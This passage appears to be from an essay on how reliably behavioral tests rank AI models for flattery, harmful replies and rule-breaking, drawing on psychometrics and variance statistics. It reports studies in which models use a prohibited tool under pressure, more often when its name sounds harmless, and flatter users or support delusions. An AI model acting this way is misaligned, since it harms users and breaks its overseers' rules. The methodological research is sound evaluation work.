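The few available retests of similar tasks for young children are encouraging. In *Executive Function in Preschool Children* (2011), 151 children did a set of tasks twice on the same day. Retest reliability was acceptable for the delay tasks with a real reward, but not for the more abstract ones. *Inhibitory Dimensions and Delay of Gratification* quotes a retest correlation of 0.95 from earlier work on a different task, in which a child must not peek while an adult noisily wraps a gift for a minute. Neither result shows that one marshmallow test would rank children the same way a month later.

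There is much more evidence on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to choose between smaller amounts of money now and larger amounts later. They then often fit a curve of this form:

present value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

A person who finds $15 today and $25 in 60 days equally attractive has a k of about 0.011 per day. A higher k means less patience. Each person makes many such choices, and the estimate of k draws on all of them.

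These measures often rank people fairly consistently. According to *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, Kirby and colleagues found a retest reliability of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. The virtual reality study tested people three times, about four days apart, and found good to excellent reliability. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research*, a review, describes the one-year figures as comparable to those for personality traits. The rankings also carry over between formats. *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks* reports a correlation of 0.79 between choices people read about and choices they learned through experience.

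Other studies found lower retest correlations. *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans* reported 0.52 to 0.59, and *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* reported 0.51 for a standard questionnaire among 97 people. The lowest figures, about 0.4 after three weeks, come from a shortened phone version in *The Digital Marshmallow Test (DMT) Diagnostic and Monitoring Mobile Health App*.

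Discounting measures are probably more reliable than the Stroop effect partly because they don't subtract the score in one condition from the score in another. Their reliability doesn't mean the marshmallow test is reliable too, since choosing between sums of money is a different activity from sitting alone with a marshmallow.

Discounting also shows that a test can rank people fairly consistently without predicting much about them. The 113 Stanford participants answered 40 questions about whether to take money now or later. Their answers had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the other ten mid-life outcomes, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Nobody retested these questions, but if they were about as reliable as similar questionnaires, measurement error can't explain most of why the correlations were so weak.

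### Consequences for testing AI models

Testing an AI model once in one elaborate scenario has the same limitation as testing a child with a single wait. AI researchers can more easily repeat the test, because they can start the model afresh, while a child remembers whether the adult came back. But repetition only measures how consistently the model behaves in that scenario. The index that Benjamin and colleagues built contained 86 different responses, and it would probably have predicted less if it had contained 86 answers to the same question.

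Repeating a test also doesn't help when its score has a cap. In the later cohort, 55% of the children reached the seven-minute limit. Both children had reached it in about 30% of all pairs, so the test could not rank one above the other. The same happens with a probe on which most models flatter the user every time.

The hardest problem to detect is that individuals may understand the same situation differently. Research described by UC Davis links children's waiting for food and for gifts to their culture's conventions. A child whose family always waits for everyone before eating might outlast a classmate when the reward is a marshmallow but give up first when it is a present. Similarly, one AI model might treat a scenario as real while another treats it as fiction or as a test. Their scores would then reflect that difference as well as any difference in disposition.

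Pesch and Koenig varied what children had reason to believe about the adult, but each child took part in only one condition. Their experiment therefore shows that the average wait changed, but not whether the children's ranking would have changed too. With AI models, researchers can run every model in every condition and compare the rankings.

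## Stating what is ranked and among which models

Before running every model in every condition, an evaluator needs to write down what the ranking is supposed to show. "Model A is more sycophantic than model B" is too vague to test. A testable version is "Among the eight chat products on our shortlist, with each company's default settings, product A sides with users who are in the wrong more often than product B does." This version specifies the individuals being ranked, the kind of comparison and the group of models. Changing any of these can change how reliable the same test is.

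### What counts as one individual

The individual model being ranked could be a set of weights (the numbers a model learned in training), the weights with a particular reasoning setting, or a product with its scaffold and system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model). *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and GPT-5 with minimal effort as two models, and calls a model plus its scaffold a system.

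Whether an evaluator is ranking products or weights determines which differences count as error. Suppose the evaluator tests each model once, with its own company's system prompt. Differences between the weights contribute a variance of 25 to the scores, the prompts' effects on particular models contribute another 25, and random error contributes 25. If the evaluator is ranking products, the prompt effects are part of what the test should measure, and the reliability is 50 / 75 = 0.67. But the prompt effects count as error if the evaluator is ranking weights, and the reliability is then 25 / 75 = 0.33.

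The reliability of a ranking can depend on what is ranked. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), AI judges scored the quality of answers from 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. On questions from MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, the configurations accounted for 56% of the variance between the 42 model-configuration combinations. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability could reach at most 0.60 for ranking the combinations and 0.40 for ranking the models. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that agent benchmarks ranked systems much more reliably than the underlying models.

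Someone buying a product should usually rank products, because that is what they will use. Someone who wants to know which company's training produces less flattery should rank weights, and therefore has to test each model with several prompts and scaffolds. It is easy to test products and then mistakenly draw conclusions about weights. Klem and Peters found that a model's behavior can differ with how it is accessed, as DeepSeek took the user's side about twice as often through the developer interface as on the public site.

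### Orders, gaps and thresholds

An evaluator may want to know which model scores higher, how much higher, or whether a model's score exceeds some limit. The order is usually the easiest to establish, because anything that shifts every model's score equally leaves the order unchanged.

A change that shifts every model's score equally can still change which models pass a threshold. Suppose a company releases only models that score below 30 on a flattery probe, and the error in one run has a standard deviation of 5 points. A model with a true score of 27 would pass in about 73% of runs. If the company switches to a judge that adds 4 points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same on average, but this model now passes in only 42% of runs. Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they checked.

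For a claim about the size of a gap, the evaluator needs the error in points. Anand uses the standard formula for the smallest difference that a test can detect with 95% confidence:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With an error SD of 5, this is about 14 points. The formula does not include the between-model variance, so the result does not depend on which other models are compared, as long as the error stays the same.

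Claims about order also differ in strength, from naming the top model to ranking all of them. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a capability test with 899 questions, the top model kept first place in 94% of random draws of half the questions. But even the full test could not separate models less than about 2 points apart. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, GPT-6-Astra came first in 97% of random redraws of the problems. These results support claims about the top model better than claims about the complete order. They also account only for the choice of questions, not for other sources of error such as the scaffold.

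The claim should also say what happens when a model declines to answer. In one test in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), models had to choose between equally qualified job candidates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, so it had no score and dropped out of the ranking. Refusing may well be the right behavior, but counting it as the lowest possible bias would reward any model that refuses, so the researchers suggest reporting refusals separately.

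### The same test with different models

A test's reliability depends on both the test and the models being tested. If a test's error has an SD of 5 points and an evaluator gives it to a wide range of old and new models whose true scores have an SD of 12, its reliability is 144 / (144 + 25) = 0.85. Among only the leading models, whose true scores have an SD of 3, its reliability falls to 0.26, as it was for Probe A, even though the test is equally precise. Psychologists call this range restriction.

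Guey and colleagues gave ten tests of occupational gender bias to ten leading models. Eight of the tests clearly detected bias, but none ranked the models well. The highest reliability, estimated by comparing two halves of each test, was 0.57, and several estimates were near or below zero. When they added six older or smaller models, reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for a test in which models write descriptions of people, from 0.11 to 0.22 for one that asks them to agree or disagree with opposing statements, and from 0.04 to 0.13 for an opinion survey.

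Range restriction predicts this result, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and the 95% interval around the 0.39 runs from −0.20 to 0.97. The added models were not given the two most reliable tests.

Anand found the same pattern in judged quality. Differences between systems made up 4.5% of the variance in MT-Bench scores across all 42 systems, but 2.8% among ten current leading models. On a set of questions chosen because they separated systems well, the share fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. The share fell less on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 19.2% to 15.7%.

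The claim that the leading models are all alike can be true on one test and false on another. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, where both were near the ceiling, but *FrontierMat* separated them by 18.7 points.

An evaluator can often adjust a reliability published for a different group of models to fit their own shortlist. The error variance equals the variance of the observed scores multiplied by (1 − reliability), so published scores with an SD of 13 and a reliability of 0.85 have an error variance of about 25. If the observed scores of the shortlisted models have an SD of 5.8, or a variance of 34, the reliability for the shortlist is about 1 − 25 / 34 = 0.26.

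This assumes the error is equally large in both groups, which may be wrong when scores are percentages. With 100 independent replies, the standard error is about 5 points for a rate of 50% but only about 2 points for a rate of 95%.

Adding weak models to a comparison is an easy way to raise a test's reliability, but it doesn't help someone choose between two leading models. Conversely, a test that can't rank the leading models may still be useful for choosing between one of them and a much older model. Checkpoints of one model are another population, and their true scores may differ even less than those of the leading models.

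### From reliability to a decision

A reliability of 0.26 or 0.80 is hard to act on. It is easier to ask how often one run of the test would put two models in the right order. If the two models come at random from the population, and true scores and errors follow bell curves, the answer is:

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

The test orders two models correctly when their observed gap has the same sign as their true gap. Reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, so its square root is the correlation between the two gaps. The signs match half the time when this correlation is 0 and always when it is 1. For correlations in between, the formula takes the angle whose sine is the correlation, divides it by 180 degrees (π in the formula), and adds the result to 1/2. For example, a reliability of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.71, which is the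 sine of 45 degrees. That is a quarter of 180 degrees, so the chance of a correct order is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

| Reliability | One run gets the order right | Two runs give the same order | Pairs in the wrong order among ten models (out of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 67% | 59% | 15 |
| 0.50 | 75% | 67% | 11 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 80% | 7 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 86% | 5 |

(The first row uses the unrounded reliability, 9 / 34.)

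Two runs agree with each other less often than either agrees with the true ranking, because both contain error. Even with a reliability of 0.90, a ranking of ten models would typically put about five pairs in the wrong order, though mostly pairs whose true scores are close.

The reliability a ranking needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. A buyer choosing between two similar products at the same price can reasonably act on a ranking that is right 75% of the time, because the alternative is choosing at random. I'd want considerably higher reliability before publishing a list that names the worst model.

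The formula gives an average over random pairs. For two particular models, the chance of ranking them correctly depends on the gap between their true scores and the size of the error. With an error SD of 5, one run gets the order right 56% of the time if the true gap is 1 point, 66% if it is 3 points, and 92% if it is 10. Neighbors in a ranking are usually close, so their order is much less certain than the average suggests. Anand estimates that a single judge would misorder neighboring systems in the true top ten 45% to 49% of the time.

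The formula can also mislead when one model is unlike all the others. Guey and colleagues included a test that asks models to compare groups of people, with "equal" as the neutral answer. The median model gave this answer 98% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash gave it only 45%. The test's reliability was 0.39, from which the formula predicts that 71% of pairs will be ordered correctly. But nearly all of the signal came from Gemini. A test that always identified Gemini but ordered the other nine models by chance would get 27 of the 45 pairs right on average, or 60%, and would be useless for choosing among those nine.

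### Whether models are individuals

Psychologists developed these statistics for people, but there are far fewer AI models than people, and many models are closely related. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of which came from very few pretrained ones. They regard it as an open question what a representative sample of models would be, and even whether a model is an individual, a population or something else.

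I don't think the lack of a representative sample is a serious obstacle to ranking a fixed list of models. A buyer choosing among eight models doesn't need them to represent any others. If two of the eight share an ancestor and behave alike, they are hard to tell apart, and the reliability should reflect that. Shared ancestry becomes a problem when researchers generalize to models they haven't tested, because ten close relatives provide less information than ten unrelated models.

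The small number of models also makes reliability hard to estimate. Even with 42 systems, Anand's uncertainty about the between-system variance was larger than the estimate, but the smallest detectable difference was known to within about 7%. So it makes sense to report the error in points alongside any reliability estimate.

Fifty runs of one model are fifty measurements of one individual, so they help estimate error but don't enlarge the sample of models. Researchers can enter the same model twice under different names and see whether the test finds a difference. Anand did this with independent sets of answers from identical systems, and the usual procedure wrongly reported a difference 2.5% of the time.

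Whether models have lasting differences at all is a separate question. In *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026), ten open-weight models rated over 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and emotional intensity, five times each. On average, 16.9% of the variance came from particular models rating particular words in their own way. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires five times, and the answers were consistent enough to identify which model had given them. In contrast, *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' personality scores varied more between repetitions than people's did.

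The 16.9% describes which words a model rates unusually high or low. This pattern can make a model recognizable without providing a way to rank it against others. A ranking by average rating would instead use each model's general tendency to rate high or low, which Kriegmair and Wulff treat as response bias.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that this kind of bias dominates personality scores. Their questionnaire included statements with opposite meanings, such as worrying about things and keeping one's cool. People who agree more with one kind tend to agree less with the other, but across 56 models, those that agreed more with one kind tended to agree more with the other too. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.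 The problem was smaller in proprietary models but remained. A questionnaire could therefore rank models consistently on how readily they choose high numbers, while its users believe it ranks them on anxiety.

### Personas as a sample

Some researchers make up for the shortage of models by asking one model to play many people. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave each of 18 models personality questionnaires under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short biographies with varied instructions. They calculated reliability within each model, treating the 1,250 sets of answers much as if they came from 1,250 people.

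There are good reasons to do this. Many standard checks, such as whether the items of a questionnaire measure the same thing, need hundreds of respondents who differ from one another. Models also take on different characters when users ask them to, so a single result without a persona may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other roles. *Measure what Matters* (2025), for example, found that giving a model a persona systematically shifted its behavior.

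*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models* raises the main objection, that the results may depend on which personas the researchers choose. The study therefore counts each of its 17 models as one respondent and omits the statistics that need a proper sample of individuals.

Counting each model as one respondent is the right approach for ranking models. Suppose two models each play 100 characters, the characters' true scores have an SD of 15, and the error has an SD of 5. The reliability within each model is 225 / 250 = 0.90, so the test can distinguish the characters. But this doesn't show that it can rank the models, which could have the same average.

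Persona studies can compare how well models stay in character. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models play figures such as Gandalf, and measured whether the characters' ranking on values such as benevolence stayed the same when the topic of conversation changed. The average correlation was 0.43 for the most consistent model and 0.15 to 0.20 for the two versions of GPT-3.5. These models are now old, but the method still works for ranking models on consistency in role-play. A model that ranks first may be no more benevolent than the others.

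Personas can still help rank models if every model plays the same ones. The persona is then a facet, like the wording of a question, and the evaluator can check whether the models keep the same order across personas. If a company is choosing which of several characters to give its chatbot, the characters are the individuals being ranked, and the company needs to know the test's reliability within that one model.

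## Repeating the test: random variation, item samples and judges

The easiest way to check a ranking is to run the same probe again on the same models and see whether they keep their order. Scores can change between runs for three reasons. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The researchers may use different items (the individual questions or scenarios in the probe). The scoring may also change, because the judge's output is partly random or the researchers have switched judges.

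An ordinary rerun uses the same items and judge, so it shows how much randomness in the replies affects the ranking, but not how much a different set of items or another judge would change it. If the order changes in a rerun, the ranking contains a lot of error, but even an order that stays the same may depend on the researchers' choice of items and judge.

### The error in a single rate

Most probes produce a rate, such as the percentage of scenarios in which a model flatters the user. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For independent items with one reply each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula:

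standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of items)

Suppose model A flatters the user in 20 of 100 scenarios and model B does so in 26 of another 100. The standard errors are 4.0 and 4.4 points, and the standard error of the gap is √(4.0² + 4.4²) = 5.9 points. The observed gap of 6 points is about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18 points, so model A could still be the one that flatters more.

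Halving the standard error of the gap takes four times as many items, so reducing it to 2 points would take about 880 items per model. If the true gap is 6 points, a test with 100 items puts the two models in the right order about 84% of the time, and a test with 880 items almost always does.

The formula fails when items are related. Miller recalculated the standard error for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, and it was three times what the formula gives. About a ninth as many independent questions would give the same precision. Behavioral probes have the same problem when they contain several versions of one scenario. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six wordings of each of 30 questions about whether a model seeks more resources or access than its task needs. Its error estimates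 are based on 30 independent items, not 180.

### New replies or new scenarios

Miller also splits the variance in scores into two parts. Some scenarios draw out flattery more often than others, and the model's reply to any one scenario is partly random. If every scenario gets the same number of runs, then:

standard error = √((variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / runs) / number of scenarios)

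Suppose a probe has 50 scenarios and a mean rate of 20%. The variance of a single reply is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. If half of that is between scenarios and half is between runs of the same scenario, each part is 0.08. The standard error is then 5.7 points with one run per scenario, 4.4 with five and 4.2 with ten. More reruns can't bring it below 4.0, because they only make the estimate for these 50 scenarios more precise. Running 100 scenarios once each also gives a standard error of 4.0 points, with only 100 replies.

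A researcher who overlooks this can become very confident in a poor estimate. Running the 50 scenarios 100 times produces 5,000 replies, for which the formula for independent items would give a standard error of 0.6 points, although the real standard error is still 4.0 points.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, to make reruns agree. Suppose a model's chance of flattering the user is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across scenarios. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely reply, so a 60% chance of flattery in a scenario becomes 100%. In Miller's version of this example, the variance between scenarios triples. The reruns then agree perfectly, but their average is no more accurate than a single run at the normal temperature, and further runs can't improve it.

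Whether the choice of scenarios counts as error depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where those exact questions are what matters. In that case, rerunning the same questions is enough to estimate the error. But a claim about a disposition covers many situations outside the probe, so the choice of scenarios nearly always counts as error.

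### Giving every model the same scenarios

If both models face the same scenarios, part of this error cancels. An unusually provocative set of scenarios raises both models' rates, which affects the gap less than it affects either rate. Miller recommends calculating the gap separately for each scenario and estimating the error from those gaps. This uses the fact that:

variance of the gap = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

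Suppose that both models are like the one above and tend to flatter in the same scenarios, so that their true rates correlate at 0.75 across scenarios. With 50 scenarios, the standard error of the gap is:

| | One run | Ten runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different scenarios for each model | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Same scenarios for both | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

Reruns help more when the models share scenarios, because the choice of scenarios then causes much less of the remaining error. The last 2.8 points of error come from scenarios that affect the two models differently, and again only more scenarios would reduce them.

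Wang measured these effects across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant under the basic method. Either comparing them problem by problem or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. On most tests, random variation in the answers added more error to these paired comparisons than the choice of questions did.

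Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb, when two models answer the same items, the error of the gap between their scores is about as large as the error of one model's score. By that rule, the comparison between 20% and 26% would need about 440 shared items instead of 880 separate ones. But all of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers. Pairing helps less if models differ a lot in which situations lead them to flatter, and such differences could well be more common than differences in which programming problems are hard for them.

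*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's formula to any number of models that answer the same questions.

### Retests of AI models

Researchers have repeated quite a few tests on AI models, and the models often behave consistently. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, for example, a classifier trained on four of each model's five runs identified which of nine models had produced the remaining run 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was as high as 78% when it was trained on answers in one language and tested on another. But the researchers in this study asked again, up to four times, whenever a model refused or gave an unusable answer, which hides some of the variation between single replies.

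Kaplan's retest is closer to the probes that safety researchers use. It covered self-interest, acceptance of human oversight and harmful requests, but not deception. Kaplan ran 40 versions of two small open-weight models through each probe twice. On self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points, so the error in one run was roughly 2 points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The harmful-request probe, which had only 35 questions, was much less precise. The refusal rate would have to change by 11 to 23 points for Kaplan to have a good chance of detecting it.

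Individual refusals can also change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6% of the prompts. These mistakes matter less for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular request is safe, because they go in both directions and partly cancel in the overall rate.

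As the first of these figures shows, a temperature of zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models do each task five times, with tools such as a web browser. They set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the models still often succeeded in one run and failed in another. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and calculations are rounded slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch.

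### Consistent models and reliable rankings

None of these results estimates how reliably a test ranks models. Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in an engineering sense, for how dependably one agent behaves, which is useful to know but doesn't compare models with one another. For each task, their measure of consistent outcomes is (2 × success rate − 1)², which is 1 for a model that always succeeds and also for one that always fails.

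The questionnaire study reports high ICCs, but the main ones are calculated separately for each model. They show whether the items a model rated highly in one run also got high ratings in the next. If nine models gave identical and perfectly repeatable answers, each would have an ICC of 1, even though their answers could not be used to rank them.

The reliability of a ranking also depends on how much the models differ. With Kaplan's error of about 2 points, reliability would be about 0.96 if the models' true scores had an SD of 10, but only about 0.5 if the SD were 2.

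Wang and colleagues found that models' personality scores vary more between repetitions than people's do. By the same reasoning, this makes a good ranking harder to get, but one is still possible if the models differ enough.

Even an ICC calculated across models can be too high if every run uses the same items and the same judge. Suppose several of a probe's 50 scenarios happen to be about money, and one model is unusually agreeable about money. That model will score high in every rerun, so an effect of the choice of scenarios looks like a lasting difference between models. A rerun ICC is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well the ranking would hold with new scenarios.

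### Models that change without notice

The time between runs matters too, because companies can change a model while keeping its name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 20-turn conversations from 14 starting points. The team ran the tests in October 2025 and compared the results with those from SpiralBench, a benchmark that had used the same starting points in August.

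In the August results, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and support for delusions, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. In October, the model accessed under the same name and through the same developer interface showed more helpful than harmful behavior, by a similar factor. The results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a difference in how the two teams ran the test caused the reversal, although 14 conversations per model is a small sample.

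Rerunning a probe on the same afternoon measures random variation, while rerunning it two months later also measures any change to the model. Someone ranking particular versions should treat a changed model as a new individual and test all the models within a few days of one another. Someone choosing a product for the next year should count such changes as error, because the product may change after the test.

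It helps to include a model that can't have changed, such as an open-weight model on the researcher's own server. If its score moves too, something about the test has changed, although small movements are normal even for an unchanged model. Kaplan found differences of up to about 3 points when the same unmodified model ran on different server instances.

### Changing the judge

Studies seem to disagree about how much error AI judges add. When the judge in Kaplan's study scored 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in a comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that judges were the largest source of uncertainty in a safety score.

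Kaplan tested whether one judge agrees with itself, while Messing tested whether three judges agree with one another. Messing used 141 replies from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%. A judge can therefore give very consistent scores that differ from another judge's.

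Adding more items narrows the reported interval but doesn't remove this error, because the score still depends on the choice of judge. In Messing's safety and political examples, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small.

A judge's overall strictness doesn't affect the ranking, though, because it shifts every model's score equally. Messing's analysis can't show how often judges are harsher on particular models, because it treats each reply as a separate item, whichever model wrote it.

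*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) looked at rankings directly. Six models each replied to 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored all the replies under 12 differently worded sets of instructions that shared a definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful replies ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording. Most of this variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where it is often debatable whether a reply is harmful. The harmful rate shifted by up to 39.6 percentage points for these requests and by at most 5.4 for any other category.

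The ranking changed much less. Zhang measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.89 across prompts, so two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest, though it tied once with GPT-4.1.

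The reversals were between models in the middle of the ranking. In the published rates, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swap places under two of the 12 prompts, both times by less than 2 points, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet swap under one, by 0.6 points. These gaps are so small that a different sample of requests could easily change the order. When Zhang redrew the requests at random, GLM-5 and Sonnet ranked in different orders under different prompts in 84% of the draws. The same happened with GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 in 52%, so first place is less secure than the published rates suggest.

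The models' ranking was much more stable than the gaps between them. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points above it under another. I trust these results to show that DeepSeek V3 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4.1, but not how many more.

Zhang's agreement figure probably overstates how closely a full repeat would reproduce the ranking. Each model gave one reply to each request, at a temperature of zero, and all 12 prompts scored those same replies. New replies would add random variation, which matters most for models that are already close. The judge was also one of the six models, and if it favored its own replies under every prompt, this design would not reveal it. In a supplementary check with three judges, the average tau fell to 0.74, which means that two rankings ordered about two of the 15 pairs of models differently. That check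 gave different prompts to different judges, so it can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, varied more of these things at once. They gave ten models 20 real conflicts from work and personal life, collected five replies per model to each, and had all ten models rate every reply ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated the least sycophantic, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 the most. Collecting and rating this many replies should average out most of the randomness in the replies and much of the disagreement between judges. But with only 20 conflicts, the choice of conflicts is probably the main remaining source of error.

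Using human judges doesn't avoid the problem. In the study of delusional conversations, two research assistants graded every ChatGPT reply, and their scores for specific behaviors correlated at only 0.41. GPT-5 graded the same replies, and each assistant agreed more closely with it than with the other assistant. Even so, Kirgis and colleagues reached the same main conclusions whichever grader they used, including that ChatGPT-5 behaved better than ChatGPT-4o on the public chat site. ChatGPT-4o's rate of harmful behavior there was about three times ChatGPT-5's, a large enough difference to detect despite considerable disagreement about individual replies.

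## Changing the wording, the scenario and the setting

A ranking can stay the same with new replies, new items and a new judge, yet hold only for one way of asking. A harder check tests the same disposition while varying conditions that shouldn't affect it, such as the wording of a request, the scenario or the tools the model has. For example, if a company claims that one model is less willing than another to break safety rules, renaming a tool shouldn't change their order.

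*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tried this with twelve models. Each model got tasks that it could in principle finish with either of two tools. The safe tool always returned an error. The other tool worked, but the instructions prohibited its use and described the harm it would do. Messages then put the model under growing pressure to finish, and the researchers measured the share of scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool at any point. They ran the test once with tool names that revealed the danger, such as "force privilege escalation for log access", and once with harmless-sounding names, such as "enable direct log access mode". The tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same.

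Two older OpenAI models changed places:

| | Alarming name | Harmless-sounding name | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% | +43.5 |
| o3-mini | 33.2% | 50.8% | +17.6 |

The benchmark has 979 scenarios, so the random choice of scenarios typically shifts the gap between two models by only about 2 points, which is too little to explain the reversal.

The two scores rose by about 31 points on average. If both had risen by exactly that much, o4-mini would have ended at 46% and o3-mini at 64%, in the same order as before. The order reversed because o4-mini's score rose by 26 points more than o3-mini's. It helps to split each score into parts:

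score = overall average + model effect + condition effect + model-by-condition interaction + error

Like a judge's overall strictness, the condition effect is the same for every model and leaves the order alone. The interaction is specific to one model in one condition, so it can change the order. This is the model-by-facet interaction, with the tool's name as the facet. If a claim covers both kinds of name but the test uses only one, the interaction counts as error:

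reliability = between-model variance / (between-model variance + interaction variance + error variance)

For all twelve models, the published scores imply a between-model variance of about 391 and a combined interaction and error variance of about 92. A ranking based on one kind of name therefore has a reliability of roughly 0.81 when used for a claim about both kinds. The two full rankings have a rank correlation of 0.93, and only 6 of the 66 pairs of models are ordered differently.

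An interaction doesn't always change the models' order. Harmless-sounding names also reduced the standard deviation of the scores from 27 points to 16, partly because several models already used the forbidden tool in more than 70% of scenarios, so their scores couldn't rise much further. This narrowing counts as an interaction, but it wouldn't by itself make any two models swap ranks.

Whether a change affects models equally also depends on the scale used to measure it. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure changes in odds. Doubling the odds takes a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 33% to 50%, or from 96% to about 98%, so the same change in odds can be a very different change in percentage points. Switching scales cannot remove a reversal, however, and it does not always make effects equal. In the table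 above, the effects are unequal in percentage points and also in odds, which rose almost eightfold for o4-mini's use of the forbidden tool and roughly doubled for o3-mini's.

### Flattery under different social cues

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, took advice questions, moral conflicts and doubtful statements from the ELEPHANT test and wrote eight versions of each. One version was neutral. In the others, the user sounded certain, hedged, asked for reassurance, was upset, said other people agreed, said other people disagreed, or asked for an independent judgment. Nine open-weight models answered every version.

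The cues changed the average rate considerably. Models agreed with doubtful statements 22 percentage points more often when users asked for reassurance than under the neutral version, and 20 points less often when users asked for an independent judgment. In moral conflicts where an online community had blamed the writer, asking for reassurance raised the rate by 15 points and asking for an independent judgment lowered it by 4. The researchers reworded three of the cues on a subset of the items and found similar effects, except that the effect of distress on the doubtful statements was close to zero and changed sign.

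They also gave each model a sensitivity score, the share of pairs of versions for which the model labeled the same situation differently. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.234 on the doubtful statements, close to the 0.25 (7 / 28) it would score if one of the eight versions changed the label in every situation.

These results show changes in rate and differences in sensitivity, but Huang and colleagues don't report whether the models changed order. Unequal sensitivity doesn't prove that they did, since a model that falls from 80% to 60% still ranks above one that stays at 40%. The sensitivity score also ignores the direction of a change and includes any random variation between replies. Comparing it with the same score for reruns of one version would show how much of the score comes from the cues.

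Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models accepted a counterargument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when the models had to choose between both answers shown side by side. This difference in rate also doesn't show whether the models' ranking changed. Huang and Zhang's study of moral verdicts did compare rankings, and found almost no correlation between those from the two kinds of pushback it tested.

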